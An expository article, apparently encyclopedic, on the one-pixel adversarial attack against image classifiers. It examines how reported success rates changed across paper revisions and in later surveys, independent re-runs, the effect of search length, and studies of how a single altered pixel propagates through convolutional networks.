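Several commenters on the piece proposed a simple defence, which was to blur, rotate or add noise to the picture, classify it again, and distrust the label if it changed. Others wanted to retrain the network on the altered pictures. One commenter objected that a retrained network might just learn to smooth over an isolated odd pixel, and then fail when an attacker changed the error slightly. Athalye had similarly told the BBC that training on adversarial examples was promising but did not solve all the problems, and that almost all the defences proposed so far were "broken".

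### Old figures in new surveys

The reported success rate and confidence of the one-pixel attack changed with nearly every revision of the paper, so readers can usually tell from a survey's figures which version its writers used, or which earlier survey they relied on.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, an early survey to report the result, appeared in January 2018. It gives a success rate of 70.97% over three networks, with an average confidence of 97.47%, and introduces these figures with the word "claimed". Both figures come from the second version of the preprint and were reasonable to cite at the time. The survey also describes the method correctly, including the 400 starting candidates of five numbers each.

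*A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) repeated the same two figures almost three years later. By then Su and colleagues had published their paper in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* (October 2019) with different numbers. The 2020 survey probably took its account from the 2018 one, since both use the phrase "the concept of Differential Evolution" and both give the success rate, then the confidence, then the list of five numbers. The later survey also introduced a new error, the reverse of Hackaday's, by calling the attack's 70.97% success rate "accuracy", which in this field normally means the share of pictures a network labels correctly.

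The confidence figure became outdated sooner than the success rate. Su and colleagues reported 97.47% in the second version and 73.22% in the intermediate revision, which used a 50% stopping threshold. The 2020 survey still gives the impression that networks are almost certain of their wrong answers.

Later accounts used better figures. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives 68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53% for the three networks and 16.04% for ImageNet, all from the final version, and names the Kaggle test set. It seems to follow the original text very closely, since it reports the number of reachable classes, a result from the original paper, with the words "We also found".

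*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) is about a different kind of attack, in which someone plants a pixel in the training data so that the network later responds to it. It reports the differential evolution attack's success rates as 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and 16.04% on ImageNet. The first number is the average of the three final rates, 67.97%, with the last digit cut off. The paper leaves out the word "Kaggle", so the number appears to describe the standard CIFAR-10 test set, on which the differential evolution attack did much worse.

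| Version of the paper | Figures | Where they reappear |
|---|---|---|
| First, October 2017 | 73.8% (one pixel), 87.3% (five pixels) | BBC, Gizmodo |
| Second | 70.97%, with 97.47% confidence | *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* |
| Intermediate revision | 68.36%; ImageNet 41.22% | Hackaday |
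| Final, October 2019 | average 67.97%; ImageNet 16.04% | *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, *One Pixel is All I Need* |

The four one-pixel success rates for CIFAR-10 in the table all lie between 67% and 74%, so a reader might think the result was stable. They don't include the rates of 22.6% to 35.2% for the original test set.

### The review of October 2026

In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for work on the method published between October 2017 and February 2026, and kept 32 studies. Google Scholar alone returned 3,113 records, a rough indication of how widely the phrase was used.

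The researchers report finding 3,929 records and removing 3,647 as duplicates, which left 282. Overlap between the three databases can't explain this, because the merged list should be at least as long as the longest of the three. Google Scholar alone returned 3,113 records, so most of those would have to be copies of each other. It seems more likely that the researchers dropped many records at this step for some other reason.

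The review gives several success rates for what appears to be the same attack. Its text first reports up to 68% on CIFAR-10 and around 16% on ImageNet, which matches the final paper. A paragraph later, it says differential evolution reaches up to 42% on "CIFAR-10/ImageNet". A table of methods lists 42–71% for the two collections together, which can't be right for ImageNet if the rate there is 16%. The upper end of that range looks like the 70.97% in the paper's second version, and the lower end is near the superseded 41.22%, although that would round to 41%.

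The review's references make these figures hard to trace without going back to the original paper. Reference 3 is the journal article by Su and colleagues, but one table uses that number for an experiment on 5,000 pictures with a 58.68% success rate on LeNet, another uses it for a genetic algorithm, and the text uses it for an optimiser applied to industrial defect detection. The sentence giving the 68% and 16% figures cites reference 75, which the review's tables describe as a study of medical images.

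Morshed and colleagues warn that the studies used different images, networks and settings, so their success rates can't be ranked. They also point out that only four of the 32 studies used highly varied data, and that although they counted 28 as reproducible, only two came with complete code.

The review also cites press coverage. Its introduction cites a 2024 article on DZone, a website for programmers, for the claim that one-pixel attacks have altered the recognition of traffic signs. An experiment with physical signs that the review describes elsewhere, with 25% success at viewing angles up to 45 degrees, would have been much better support.

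Morshed and colleagues write in their abstract that one pixel can "reliably" cause confident misclassification, but they conclude in their discussion that the attack's feasibility as a real-world threat "remains limited", because camera noise, compression and changes in lighting can easily undo a one-pixel change. They want mandatory robustness tests for high-risk systems and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, but they argue that a company should not be liable merely because its product is open to a digital attack that poses no credible threat in use. They also want camera-based systems tested with attacks that work on physical objects.

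## Success rates on CIFAR-10: the authors' revisions and independent re-runs, 2017–2019

The one-pixel success rates that newspapers and surveys repeated for CIFAR-10 are roughly two to three times as high as those on the standard test images. Most of the gap comes from which images Su and colleagues attacked and which they counted. On the standard test images, they found rates of 22.6% to 35.2%, and Dan Kondratyuk, who rebuilt the attack in the Keras library, got 13% to 34% for five convolutional networks of ordinary accuracy.

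### Four versions and one changed cell

The table follows the figure through the revisions. Where a version covers several networks, the rate is the average over them.

| Version | Networks | Pictures, as that version describes them | One-pixel success rate, any wrong label | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, October 2017 | one | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 98.7% |
| Second, out by January 2018 | three | CIFAR-10 | 70.97% | 97.47% |
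| Third, February 2018 | three | 500 per network, "cifar-10 test dataset" | 68.36% | 73.22% |
| October 2019, main experiment | three | 500 per network, Kaggle test set | 67.97% | 74.03% |
| October 2019, added experiment | three | 500 per network, original test set | 29.73% | 56.74% |

Su and colleagues give only the separate rates for the last row, so its two averages are simple means of their three networks.

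The third and fourth averages differ by 0.39 percentage points, entirely because the rate for Network-in-Network fell from 72.85% in February 2018 to 71.66% in October 2019. The rates for AllConv (68.71%) and VGG16 (63.53%) are the same in both versions.

Other cells changed without explanation. The share of targeted searches that succeeded on VGG16 fell from 17.09% to 16.48%, about 27 fewer successes in 4,500 searches, but the share of VGG16 pictures with at least one success stayed at 63.53%. The three networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points. The average colour change per channel rose from 100, 114 and 115 to 123, 133 and 145, while the average number of queries stayed the same. A fresh run of a randomised search would have changed nearly every figure slightly, so these revisions look more like a recount of stored results.

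The Kaggle success rates also don't fit the stated sample of 500 pictures, which allows only multiples of 0.2%. None of the three Kaggle rates is a multiple of 0.2%, whereas the three on the original test set are (113, 176 and 157 pictures out of 500). The closest possible rate to 68.71%, for example, is 68.8%, or 344 pictures. Su and colleagues must have counted a different number of Kaggle pictures, or averaged in a way they didn't describe. Their total of 36,000 adversarial images doesn't fit either, because nine searches on each of 500 pictures make 4,500, and the five experiments they describe make 22,500.

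These slips are a reason to ignore the decimals, but they change the rates by a point or two at most. The gap between the Kaggle rates and those on the original test set is much larger, at 32 to 46 points.

### Why the confidence fell by 24 points

Between the paper's second and third versions, the success rate fell by less than three percentage points and the average confidence fell by 24. The confidence fell because Su and colleagues had lowered the stopping threshold from 99% to 50%. This should not have changed the success rate, since searching longer can't undo a success already found.

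The October 2019 version gives a 90% threshold for the same experiments, where the earlier version gave 50%. The AllConv results are identical in both versions: 68.71% success for any wrong label, 19.82% for a chosen label, 79.40% confidence and 16,000 queries. Raising the threshold to 90% would have increased the confidence and the number of queries, so these are the same runs, and one of the two stated thresholds is wrong for them.

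The figures for Network-in-Network suggest that 50% is the right threshold. Its successful searches took 31 generations on average and ended with an average confidence of 75.02%. Under a 90% stopping rule, a search that never reached 90% would have run for all 100 generations, so at most 31% of the successful searches can have fallen short. The remaining 69% or more would have ended above 90%. For the overall average to be 75%, the searches that fell short would have to average less than 42%, even after 100 generations of optimizing confidence. That is hard to believe, assuming the two averages cover the same searches.

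Across all the versions, the average confidence follows the stopping rule closely. It was about 98% when the search aimed for 99%, about 74% when it probably aimed for 50%, and about 57% on the original test set, where the target class only had to overtake the original class. The final paper still includes a 2017 picture of a dog that one pixel can turn into any of the nine other classes, "all with approximately 100% confidence", as a 99% threshold would produce.

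### Chosen labels and vulnerable pairs of classes

On the Kaggle CIFAR-10 images, targeted one-pixel attacks succeeded 19.82% of the time on AllConv, 23.15% on Network-in-Network and 16.48% on VGG16. Multiplying these rates by the nine wrong classes gives the average number of classes an image can be moved to, which is 1.8, 2.1 and 1.5 respectively. These averages appear in the October 2019 version. The February 2018 version had 1.9, 2.3 and 1.7, slightly higher than the success rates in its own table would produce.

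The average includes pictures whose label no search could change. Among the pictures that did change label, the average number of reachable labels was 2.6, 2.9 and 2.3.

The attack succeeded much more often between some pairs of classes than others. Su and colleagues found that it often changed a classification from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to automobile. The counts for each pair were roughly the same in both directions, as one would expect if many pictures of both classes lie near the boundary between them, where a small step can cross it from either side.

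The ship class was an exception on Network-in-Network. It was easy to make the network misclassify ships as other things, but hard to make it misclassify other things as ships. Su and colleagues suggest that this depends on the shape of a class's region. In a wide region, many pictures can be far from any edge. In a long, thin one, nearly every picture is close to an edge and easy to push out, while pictures from other classes are hard to push in. Su and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The exceptions also differed between networks (on AllConv the exception was deer), so they thought an attacker would find them hard to exploit.

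When they repeated the count on the original test set, dog and cat were again a vulnerable pair, and the attack often turned ships into airplanes but rarely the reverse. They describe most of these patterns as similar or identical to the Kaggle ones, which suggests that the attack crosses the same boundaries in both sets and that the Kaggle pictures lie closer to them.

### Three pixels and five pixels

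With more pixels the attack did better, at least up to three.

| Kaggle pictures | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, AllConv | 68.71% | 19.82% | 79.40% |
| Three pixels | 86.53% | 40.57% | 79.17% |
| Five pixels | 86.34% | 44.00% | 77.09% |

On average, a picture could be given 3.7 different wrong labels by changing three pixels, and 4.0 by changing five. Su and colleagues note that a considerable number of pictures could be given eight.

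The five-pixel attack did slightly worse than the three-pixel one in the first column. On the same network and images, the best possible five-pixel attack would do at least as well as the best three-pixel one, because it could leave two pixels unchanged. One possible reason for the result is that Su and colleagues used different networks. In the method section they assign both experiments to AllConv, but in the caption of the results table they assign the three-pixel attack to AllConv and the five-pixel one to Network-in-Network. If the caption is right, the two attacks differ in both network and number of pixels.

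The other possibility is that the search got harder, because a five-pixel candidate has more numbers to adjust and the population stayed at 400. Better solutions exist, but 400 candidates over 100 generations may not be enough to find them. Kondratyuk's results, where the network stays the same, support this explanation.

### What is in the Kaggle test set

In February 2018, Su and colleagues wrote that they had drawn their 500 pictures per network from the CIFAR-10 test dataset, and did not mention Kaggle. In October 2019 they reported the same AllConv and VGG16 figures as results on the "Kaggle CIFAR-10 test dataset", so the February figures were also for the Kaggle set. The October 2017 rate of 73.8% probably was too, because it is close to the Kaggle rates and far above the others, though Su and colleagues never say so.

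The Kaggle set has 300,000 pictures, thirty times as many as the original test set. Su and colleagues looked through it and found duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and some with a few random bad pixels. Kaggle didn't release the program that made these alterations. Su and colleagues defended the set as more practical, arguing that pictures in ordinary use can contain unknown noise.

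This defence has some merit, since cameras do produce blurred pictures and a classifier that works only on clean ones isn't much use. But the alterations probably make the attack easier for reasons that have little to do with single pixels. A network trained on sharp, upright pictures will often classify a blurred or rotated one with low confidence. If it gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40, almost any disturbance can reverse their order, but if it gives "cat" 0.98, the altered pixel has to change the scores far more. A picture with a few bad pixels also already contains the kind of disturbance the attack adds. Duplicates matter less, because they don't raise or lower the rate, though they make the effective sample a little smaller than the number of pictures.

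The Kaggle rate therefore measures how often changing one pixel is enough to change the network's classification of images that someone else had already damaged. Su and colleagues still call them "natural images" in the abstract and throughout the paper.

### Which pictures count

The second difference is in the labels. For the Kaggle pictures, Su and colleagues took the network's own prediction as the true label, perhaps because competition sites usually keep their test labels secret. They also included pictures that the network had classified wrongly. On the original test set, where the labels are public, they attacked only pictures that the network had classified correctly.

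Under the Kaggle procedure, an attack can succeed by correcting the network's mistake. If the network classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, the procedure treats "dog" as the true label, and changing one pixel so that the network outputs "cat" counts as a success. The network also tends to have low confidence on pictures it gets wrong, so its predictions for them should be easier to change.

One can put a ceiling on how much this matters. AllConv classified 85.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. Assume that one pixel works on 22.6% of those, as it did on the original test set, and on every single one of the other 14.4%. The combined rate would be

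0.856 × 22.6% + 14.4% = 33.7%

This is 11 points more than the rate for correctly classified pictures alone, and still less than half of the Kaggle rate.

| | AllConv | Network-in-Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Success rate on original test set, correctly classified pictures only | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Highest possible rate if misclassified pictures also counted | 33.7% | 43.5% | 42.9% |
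| Success rate on Kaggle set, all pictures | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |

Counting the misclassified pictures therefore explains at most a quarter to a third of the gap. This estimate assumes those accuracies hold for the Kaggle pictures, and the networks were probably less accurate on blurred and rotated pictures. But AllConv would have had to misclassify about 60% of the Kaggle pictures for the counting rule to explain the whole gap. Most of the rest must come from the alterations also making correctly classified pictures easier to attack.

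### What else changed between the two experiments

Su and colleagues changed the networks between the Kaggle experiment and the one on the original test set. They removed a pooling layer from Network-in-Network and a batch normalisation step from AllConv, "for better implementation", and retrained all three networks to about the same accuracy. The two rates listed under "AllConv" therefore belong to different networks. Average pooling mixes each value with its neighbours, so removing a layer of it might make Network-in-Network more sensitive to a single pixel, and that network did have the highest success rate of the three. But the rate for VGG16, which they only retrained, still fell by 32 points, so the changes to the networks are unlikely to be the main cause of the lower rates.

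The new stopping rule shouldn't have affected the success rate for any wrong label, since the label has already changed by the time the rule ends a search. It could have lowered the targeted success rate by ending some searches before the target class ranked first.

The targeted rates fell further than the others, to 3.41%, 4.78% and 5.63%. Each network's rate comes from 2,700 searches, nine on each of 300 pictures, of which 92, 129 and 152 succeeded, respectively.

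| Original test set, 300 pictures | AllConv | Network-in-Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful targeted searches, out of 2,700 | 92 | 129 | 152 |
| Pictures moved to at least one wrong label | 68 | 96 | 91 |
| Wrong labels per picture that could be moved | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

On the Kaggle set, the values in the last row would be 2.6, 2.9 and 2.3. Su and colleagues write that it was "still quite common" for a vulnerable picture to reach more than one class, which is fair for VGG16. On the other two networks, the attack could change a typical vulnerable picture to only one wrong label. This makes the clean-picture results more consistent with the explanation Hackaday's writer offered in 2018, that the attack moves a picture the network is unsure about to the second most likely class.

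A smaller search may also have lowered the targeted success rates. In an earlier description of this experiment, the authors gave each targeted search 300 candidates and 50 generations, at most 15,300 queries instead of 40,400. In October 2019 they wrote that any settings they hadn't mentioned were the same as before. If they ran the smaller search, some targeted attacks failed because the search stopped too soon.

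The sample size matters much less. With 500 images, chance can easily move a rate by four points in either direction, but the smallest gap between the two sets is 32 points.

The ranking of the networks changed along with the success rates. VGG16 was the hardest to fool on the Kaggle images, and AllConv was the hardest to fool on the original images.

### "Most of the natural images"

Su and colleagues compared their attack with the 2016 local search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan and with the fast gradient sign method. In the February 2018 version of the paper, they reported success rates for their own method of 72.85% and 63.53% on CIFAR-10 and 41.23% on ImageNet. They concluded in the table's caption that one pixel was enough to create adversarial images from "most of the natural images", which these rates support for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet.

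By October 2019 the authors had replaced the rows with results from the original test set, 35.20% for Network-in-Network and 31.40% for VGG16. They kept the caption, though both rates are well below half and the table omits AllConv, which has the lowest rate at 22.60%. In the main text they still claim that one pixel suffices for most natural images, and they call the results competitive with earlier methods that need much more distortion.

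With the new rows, the comparison is much less flattering to the one-pixel attack.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Network-in-Network | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, differential evolution | 1 | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Local search | about 30 | 97.89% | 97.98% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1,024 | 93.67% | 90.93% |

The rows still aren't quite comparable, because only the figures for the two older attacks include images the network had already misclassified. Correcting for this makes little difference. For the local search on Network-in-Network, excluding the 16.54% of images that were misclassified from the start lowers the rate from 97.89% to about 97.5%. The older results also come from networks that other people had trained. These differences don't account for the 60-point gap, which is unsurprising because changing thirty pixels has more effect than changing one.

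The caption seems to be an oversight, since the abstract of the same version correctly attributes the 67.97% to the Kaggle set. But the abstract gives no rate for the original CIFAR-10 dataset, only the statement that the authors "also show the same vulnerability" on it. Someone who read only the abstract would assume that the rate was similar.

### Kondratyuk's re-run in Keras

Kondratyuk published his code as a tutorial and called his results preliminary. He attacked seven networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 pictures for each network and each number of pixels changed. The population was 400 and the limit was 75 generations, as in October 2017, so a search could use up to 30,400 queries.

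| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | One pixel | Three pixels | Five pixels | One pixel, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 74.9% | 63% | 92% | 93% | 34.4% |
| Pure CNN | 88.8% | 13% | 58% | 63% | 6.67% |
| Network-in-Network | 90.8% | 34% | 73% | 73% | 10.0% |
| ResNet | 92.3% | 34% | 79% | 79% | 14.4% |
| DenseNet | 94.7% | 31% | 71% | 69% | 4.44% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.3% | 19% | 58% | 65% | 1.11% |
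| CapsNet | 79.8% | 19% | 39% | 36% | 0% |

LeNet is an early convolutional network, with only 62,000 weights in this version. The pure CNN, like AllConv, consists almost entirely of convolutional layers. ResNet, DenseNet and Wide ResNet are deeper networks in which layers receive the output of earlier layers directly as well as through the layers between. CapsNet is a capsule network, whose units output groups of numbers instead of single numbers.

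Two of Kondratyuk's networks have close counterparts in the authors' experiments. His 34% success rate for Network-in-Network is almost the same as their 35.20% on the original test set and about half their 71.66% on the Kaggle set. His 13% for the pure CNN is lower than their 22.60% for AllConv on the original test set and much lower than their 68.71% on the Kaggle set.

With 100 pictures, each of his rates is uncertain by several points. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval around a rate p measured on n pictures is

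p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Network-in-Network, p is 0.34 and n is 100, so the standard error is 0.047 and the 95% interval is 34% plus or minus 9.3 points, or about 25% to 43%. The authors' 35.20% is well inside this interval, and 71.66% is far outside it. The rates of 34% and 35.20% are this close partly by luck, but the choice between the two sets of figures doesn't depend on so close a match.

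The same formula gives a range of 6% to 20% for the pure CNN, which excludes the authors' 22.60%. That rate is also uncertain, with a range of about 19% to 26%. A difference this large would occur by chance in about one in eighty comparisons, so it is probably real. It doesn't necessarily mean that either experiment went wrong, because the two networks are similar but not identical, and Kondratyuk's was three percentage points more accurate.

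These intervals are also too wide to rank networks with similar success rates, such as ResNet at 34% and DenseNet at 31%, each tested on 100 pictures. The pure CNN seems harder to fool than ResNet, although it makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so accuracy alone doesn't predict resistance among the five networks.

Only LeNet comes close to the Kaggle rates on clean pictures, with one pixel changing the label of 63% of them. It is also the least accurate network in the table. This fits the idea that a high rate reflects doubtful classifications, which can come from damaged pictures or from a weak network. CapsNet fits less well, since it was nearly as inaccurate as LeNet but only 19% of its pictures changed label.

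The CapsNet result also implies that Kondratyuk left out most or all of the pictures that the network had misclassified before the attack, as Su and colleagues did on the original test set. CapsNet misclassified 20.2% of unaltered pictures. Counting these as successes would have given a rate of about 20% with no attack and a higher rate with one, but its rate was 19%.

Kondratyuk concluded that CapsNet was more resilient than all the other networks, though still vulnerable. This was true for three- and five-pixel attacks, but for one-pixel attacks CapsNet tied with Wide ResNet, and the pure CNN was more resilient than both.

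His targeted results are much less reliable than the others. Every rate in the last column is a multiple of 1/90 (6.67% is six out of 90, for example), probably because he ran nine targeted searches on each of only ten pictures. Searches on the same picture tend to succeed or fail together, so 90 searches on ten pictures give much less information than 90 searches on separate ones. His 10% for Network-in-Network is about twice the authors' 4.78%, but ten pictures are too few for that difference to mean much.

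Going from three pixels to five gained almost nothing on most networks. The success rate stayed at 73% for Network-in-Network and 79% for ResNet, and it fell slightly for DenseNet and CapsNet. Each comparison is within one network, so the mix-up in the authors' caption can't be the cause. The networks are no safer against five pixels than against three, so the search, which still used 400 candidates and 75 generations, probably didn't make full use of the two extra pixels.

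Changing three pixels instead of one raises the attack's success rate on the five convolutional networks from between 13% and 34% to between 58% and 79%. For clean pictures, "most of the natural images" would be a fair description of how many can be attacked successfully with three pixels.

### How a short search understates the attack

A search can miss a pixel that would work, so all of these success rates are lower limits on the share of pictures for which altering one pixel could change the classification. Su and colleagues expected higher rates with more generations or a larger population, and described their search as relatively small.

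Their search is much larger than the Torchattacks default, which allows 110 queries, with ten candidates and ten steps. A simple random search illustrates what such a short search can miss. If a search tries single-pixel changes at random, and a share s of the 17.2 billion possible changes would alter the label of a given picture, the chance that at least one of n tries works is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share of one-pixel changes that work on the picture | Chance of finding one in 110 tries | Chance in 40,400 tries |
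|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 33% |

A picture in the second row is vulnerable, since more than 17 million different one-pixel changes would fool the network. The short search fails to find one nine times out of ten, while the long search almost always succeeds. The two searches agree only on pictures so vulnerable that a few dozen guesses are enough to find a change that works.

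Differential evolution is meant to do better than guessing, but a population of ten gives it few candidates to combine. The starting candidates cover at most ten of the 1,024 pixel positions. Each child combines three of the ten candidates, and each place in the population gets ten chances to improve before the search ends. A population of 400 can spread out and then refine what it finds over 100 generations, but a population of ten can do little of either in ten generations.

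The authors report that trying 100 random one-pixel changes per picture fooled VGG16 on 15.57% of the Kaggle pictures, compared with 63.53% for the full search.

The difference between Kondratyuk's limit of 30,400 queries and the authors' 40,400 is trivial by comparison. A run of 30,400 random tries would succeed 95% of the time against a picture in the third row of the table.

The defaults make the attack quick and are reasonable for checking that the code runs, but they are unreliable for judging a network or a defence. If the attack changes a defended network's label on only 5% of pictures after 110 queries, the defence may be working, or the search may have been too short to find pixels that would still change the label. Running the same short search on the undefended network would help distinguish the two, because a low success rate there would also suggest that the search was too short.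 A full-length search on the defended network would give stronger evidence but take several hundred times as much computation.

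## How one changed pixel alters a network's output: studies from 2018 on

Changing one pixel can change the label a network gives an image because convolutional layers spread the change to more and more of the values computed later, and sometimes enlarge it. Researchers have measured this spread in a few networks and mapped which pixels in an image can change the label. They have had less success explaining why only some pixels have this effect.

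### From one pixel to a neighbourhood

A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small sets of weights, across the image, and each output comes from one position of one filter. If a filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and moves one pixel at a time, changing the pixel in column 10, row 10 affects the nine outputs for which the filter's centre is in columns 9 to 11 and rows 9 to 11. In a second 3 by 3 layer, those nine values feed into the 25 outputs in columns 8 to 12 and rows 8 to 12. Each further layer extends the affected square by one output on every side, so after L layers it is 2L + 1 outputs wide. In a 32 by 32 image, a change in the middle can reach every output after 16 such layers.

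Conversely, one output of the second layer depends on 25 input pixels, called its receptive field. The term comes from neuroscience, where, according to *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), it means the area of the body surface where a stimulus can trigger a reflex. Receptive fields grow faster in networks whose filters move two places at a time, or whose pooling layers replace each small block of values with its average or largest value.

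A change can reach an output without affecting it much. If a pixel changes by 90 levels and all nine weights in the filter are 1/9, each of the nine outputs changes by 10. After a second layer of the same kind, the largest of the 25 changes is still 10 and the corner ones are about 1. A filter with a weight of 8 at its centre and −1 everywhere else responds strongly to isolated spots. It turns the same 90 levels into 720 at the centre, and a second such layer raises the centre change to 6,480. In a real network, non-linear functions and normalisation complicate the sums, and each layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, so some may damp a change while others amplify it.

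### Propagation maps

Two of the three researchers who devised the one-pixel attack measured this spread. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, ran a network on an original picture and on its altered version, then compared the results layer by layer. The outputs of one filter form a grid called a feature map. If FM(i, k) is the feature map of filter k in layer i for the original picture, and FM′(i, k) is the one for the altered picture, the propagation map of layer i is

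PM(i) = max over k of |FM(i, k) − FM′(i, k)|

Each position in the map holds the largest change in any filter's output there. A second version uses the average change across filters. Vargas and Su set the top of the colour scale at the largest value in the original feature map, so a bright spot marks a change about as large as the layer's strongest normal output.

The formula in the 2019 preprint of *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* lacks absolute-value signs. Without them, the maximum would miss a place where the altered picture raised every filter's output, and increases and decreases would cancel in the average. This is probably an error in the written formula, since the preprint's abstract mentions absolute differences. Vargas and Su (2020) added the signs in the workshop version.

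Vargas and Su used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In one attack that changed the label to "automobile", the altered pixel first produced a small spot on the map. By the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map. The maximum change grew in some layers and faded slightly in others, while the average change stayed about the same and was concentrated in some filters. They reported similar maps for all the successful attacks they observed.

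They then moved the altered pixel to places where the attack failed. In a picture of a cat, the change faded until it was almost imperceptible in the last layer. But an attack can fail even when its change survives to the end. In a picture of a horse, the change spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52%, but the label stayed the same. In a picture of an airplane, the change also spread strongly, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

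The propagation map records the size of a change but not its effect on the class scores, so it can't show whether the change will alter the label. A large change doesn't alter the label if it mostly supports the correct class, if its effects on the scores cancel out, or if the correct class's score was already too far ahead.

Vargas and Su also averaged the maps over 1,000 attacks, 318 successful and 682 failed. The successful attacks were mostly near the centre of the picture. The failed attacks looked similar but tended to be farther from the centre and more evenly spread. The average change in each layer did not distinguish the two groups either. This is less surprising if differential evolution also chose the failed pixels, since it would have picked them for lowering the probability of the correct class. They would then be among the more influential pixels in their pictures, and random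 pixels would have made a better comparison. The 2020 version omits the averaged map of failed attacks and the remark about the centre, which was the only difference Vargas and Su had found between the groups.

### Moving the pixel by one place

Vargas and Su tested how much the changed pixel's position matters, in what they call a locality analysis. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures on each of two networks. For each successful attack, they applied the same colour change once to one of the eight adjacent pixels, chosen at random, and separately once to a random pixel anywhere in the picture, without a new search.

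| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful one-pixel attacks among 5,000 pictures | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
| Successful attacks that still worked on an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Successful attacks that still worked on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

When a one-pixel attack succeeded, changing an adjacent pixel instead was about seven times as likely to fool LeNet as changing a random one, and ten times as likely to fool ResNet. Even so, moving the change by one pixel made the attack fail about two times in three.

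Vargas and Su conclude that the pixels near a successful attack are "equally vulnerable". Their ResNet figures, 33% for the original attack and 31.3% for its neighbours, are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all 5,000 pictures and the second is a share of the 1,638 successful attacks. Attacks on adjacent pixels succeeded in about 513 cases, or 10% of the pictures. However, each neighbour was tried only once, with a colour chosen for a different pixel. Some of those that failed might have worked with another colour, so the true share of vulnerable neighbours is probably higher than a third.

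They explain the result by receptive fields, arguing that a change to one input affects the whole convolution, so neighbouring pixels in the same receptive field should have the same effect. This is too strong, since each position under the filter has its own weight. A more careful version holds when a 3×3 filter moves one pixel at a time. Adding the same amount to the pixel one column to the right then produces the same nine changes, each one column to the right. Later layers receive nearly the same pattern in a slightly different place, and layers that pool over a region may treat the two alike. But the non-linear functions also depend on the surrounding values, which differ from pixel to pixel, so an attack that works on one pixel can easily fail on its neighbour.

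Vargas and Su inferred the receptive-field explanation from the measured success rates. They did not move the pixel change by two, three or four places to see how quickly the success rate falls, or compare networks with different filter sizes. They took the similar rates on LeNet and ResNet as support, and the gap between 33.1% and 31.3% is small enough to be chance. But two networks is a small sample, and any network that handles neighbouring pixels in a similar way could give such a result.

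### A chequerboard of vulnerable pixels

The argument about shifted patterns fails if a filter moves two pixels at a time (a stride of two). A 3 by 3 filter with this stride covers some pixels once, with its centre weight, others twice, with its edge weights, and others four times, with its corner weights. Shifting a change by one pixel therefore alters which weights apply to it, but shifting it by two pixels does not.

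Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues (2021), in *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier*, studied a breast cancer detector, a modified ResNet-50 that takes 64 by 64 pixel images and estimates the probability that they contain mitosis (cell division). Of the 5,343 differential evolution attacks meant to lower that probability, 5,334 settled on pixels whose column and row numbers were both even, though only a quarter of all pixels meet that condition. Of the 80,725 attacks in the other direction, from normal to mitosis, 61.4% settled on even coordinates.

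They first suspected an error in their attack code but found none. They then tried a large grid of changes on a few handpicked pictures, without any evolutionary search. Taking every fifth level of red, green and blue gave 140,608 colours. With 4,096 positions, this made about 576 million altered versions of each picture, which took one graphics processor five hours. The chequerboard pattern appeared again, which makes differential evolution an unlikely cause.

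Alatalo and colleagues suggest that the stride of two in the detector's convolutional layers might produce the pattern, since a filter that is vulnerable at one position would have the same weakness at every second pixel. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not retrain the detector with a different stride.

The exhaustive maps also showed how the vulnerable pixels related to the picture's content. In one picture, the best single-pixel change lowered the detector's mitosis probability from 0.987 to 0.269, and every pixel with a meaningful effect lay inside a dark spot in the middle. In another, with a larger dark spot, the best change lowered the probability only from 0.99998 to 0.99979, and the pixels with even that slight effect were on the edge of the spot. Alatalo and colleagues think that one pixel may be too small a change for a large spot. They also found that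 successful attacks clustered near the centre of the pictures, and attributed this to preprocessing that places the important feature there.

### Saliency maps and conflicting saliency

A more general question is whether vulnerable pixels coincide with the parts of a picture that most influence the network. Researchers often find those parts with a saliency map, which gives the derivative of a class's output with respect to each pixel. In 2019 Vargas and Su suggested that adversarial changes work by disturbing this map and drawing the network's "attention" away from the object. They called this the conflicting salience hypothesis and did not settle whether it was true.

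*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) maps how sensitive DenseNet121's output is to small changes in each pixel of two pictures, one from MNIST and one from CIFAR-10. The sensitive areas lay mainly in or around the object, and the borders of the pictures mattered less. Altering the pixel ranked most sensitive in each of two pictures also markedly changed the predictions of a ResNet50, but these pictures had unusually high sensitivity scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical pictures.

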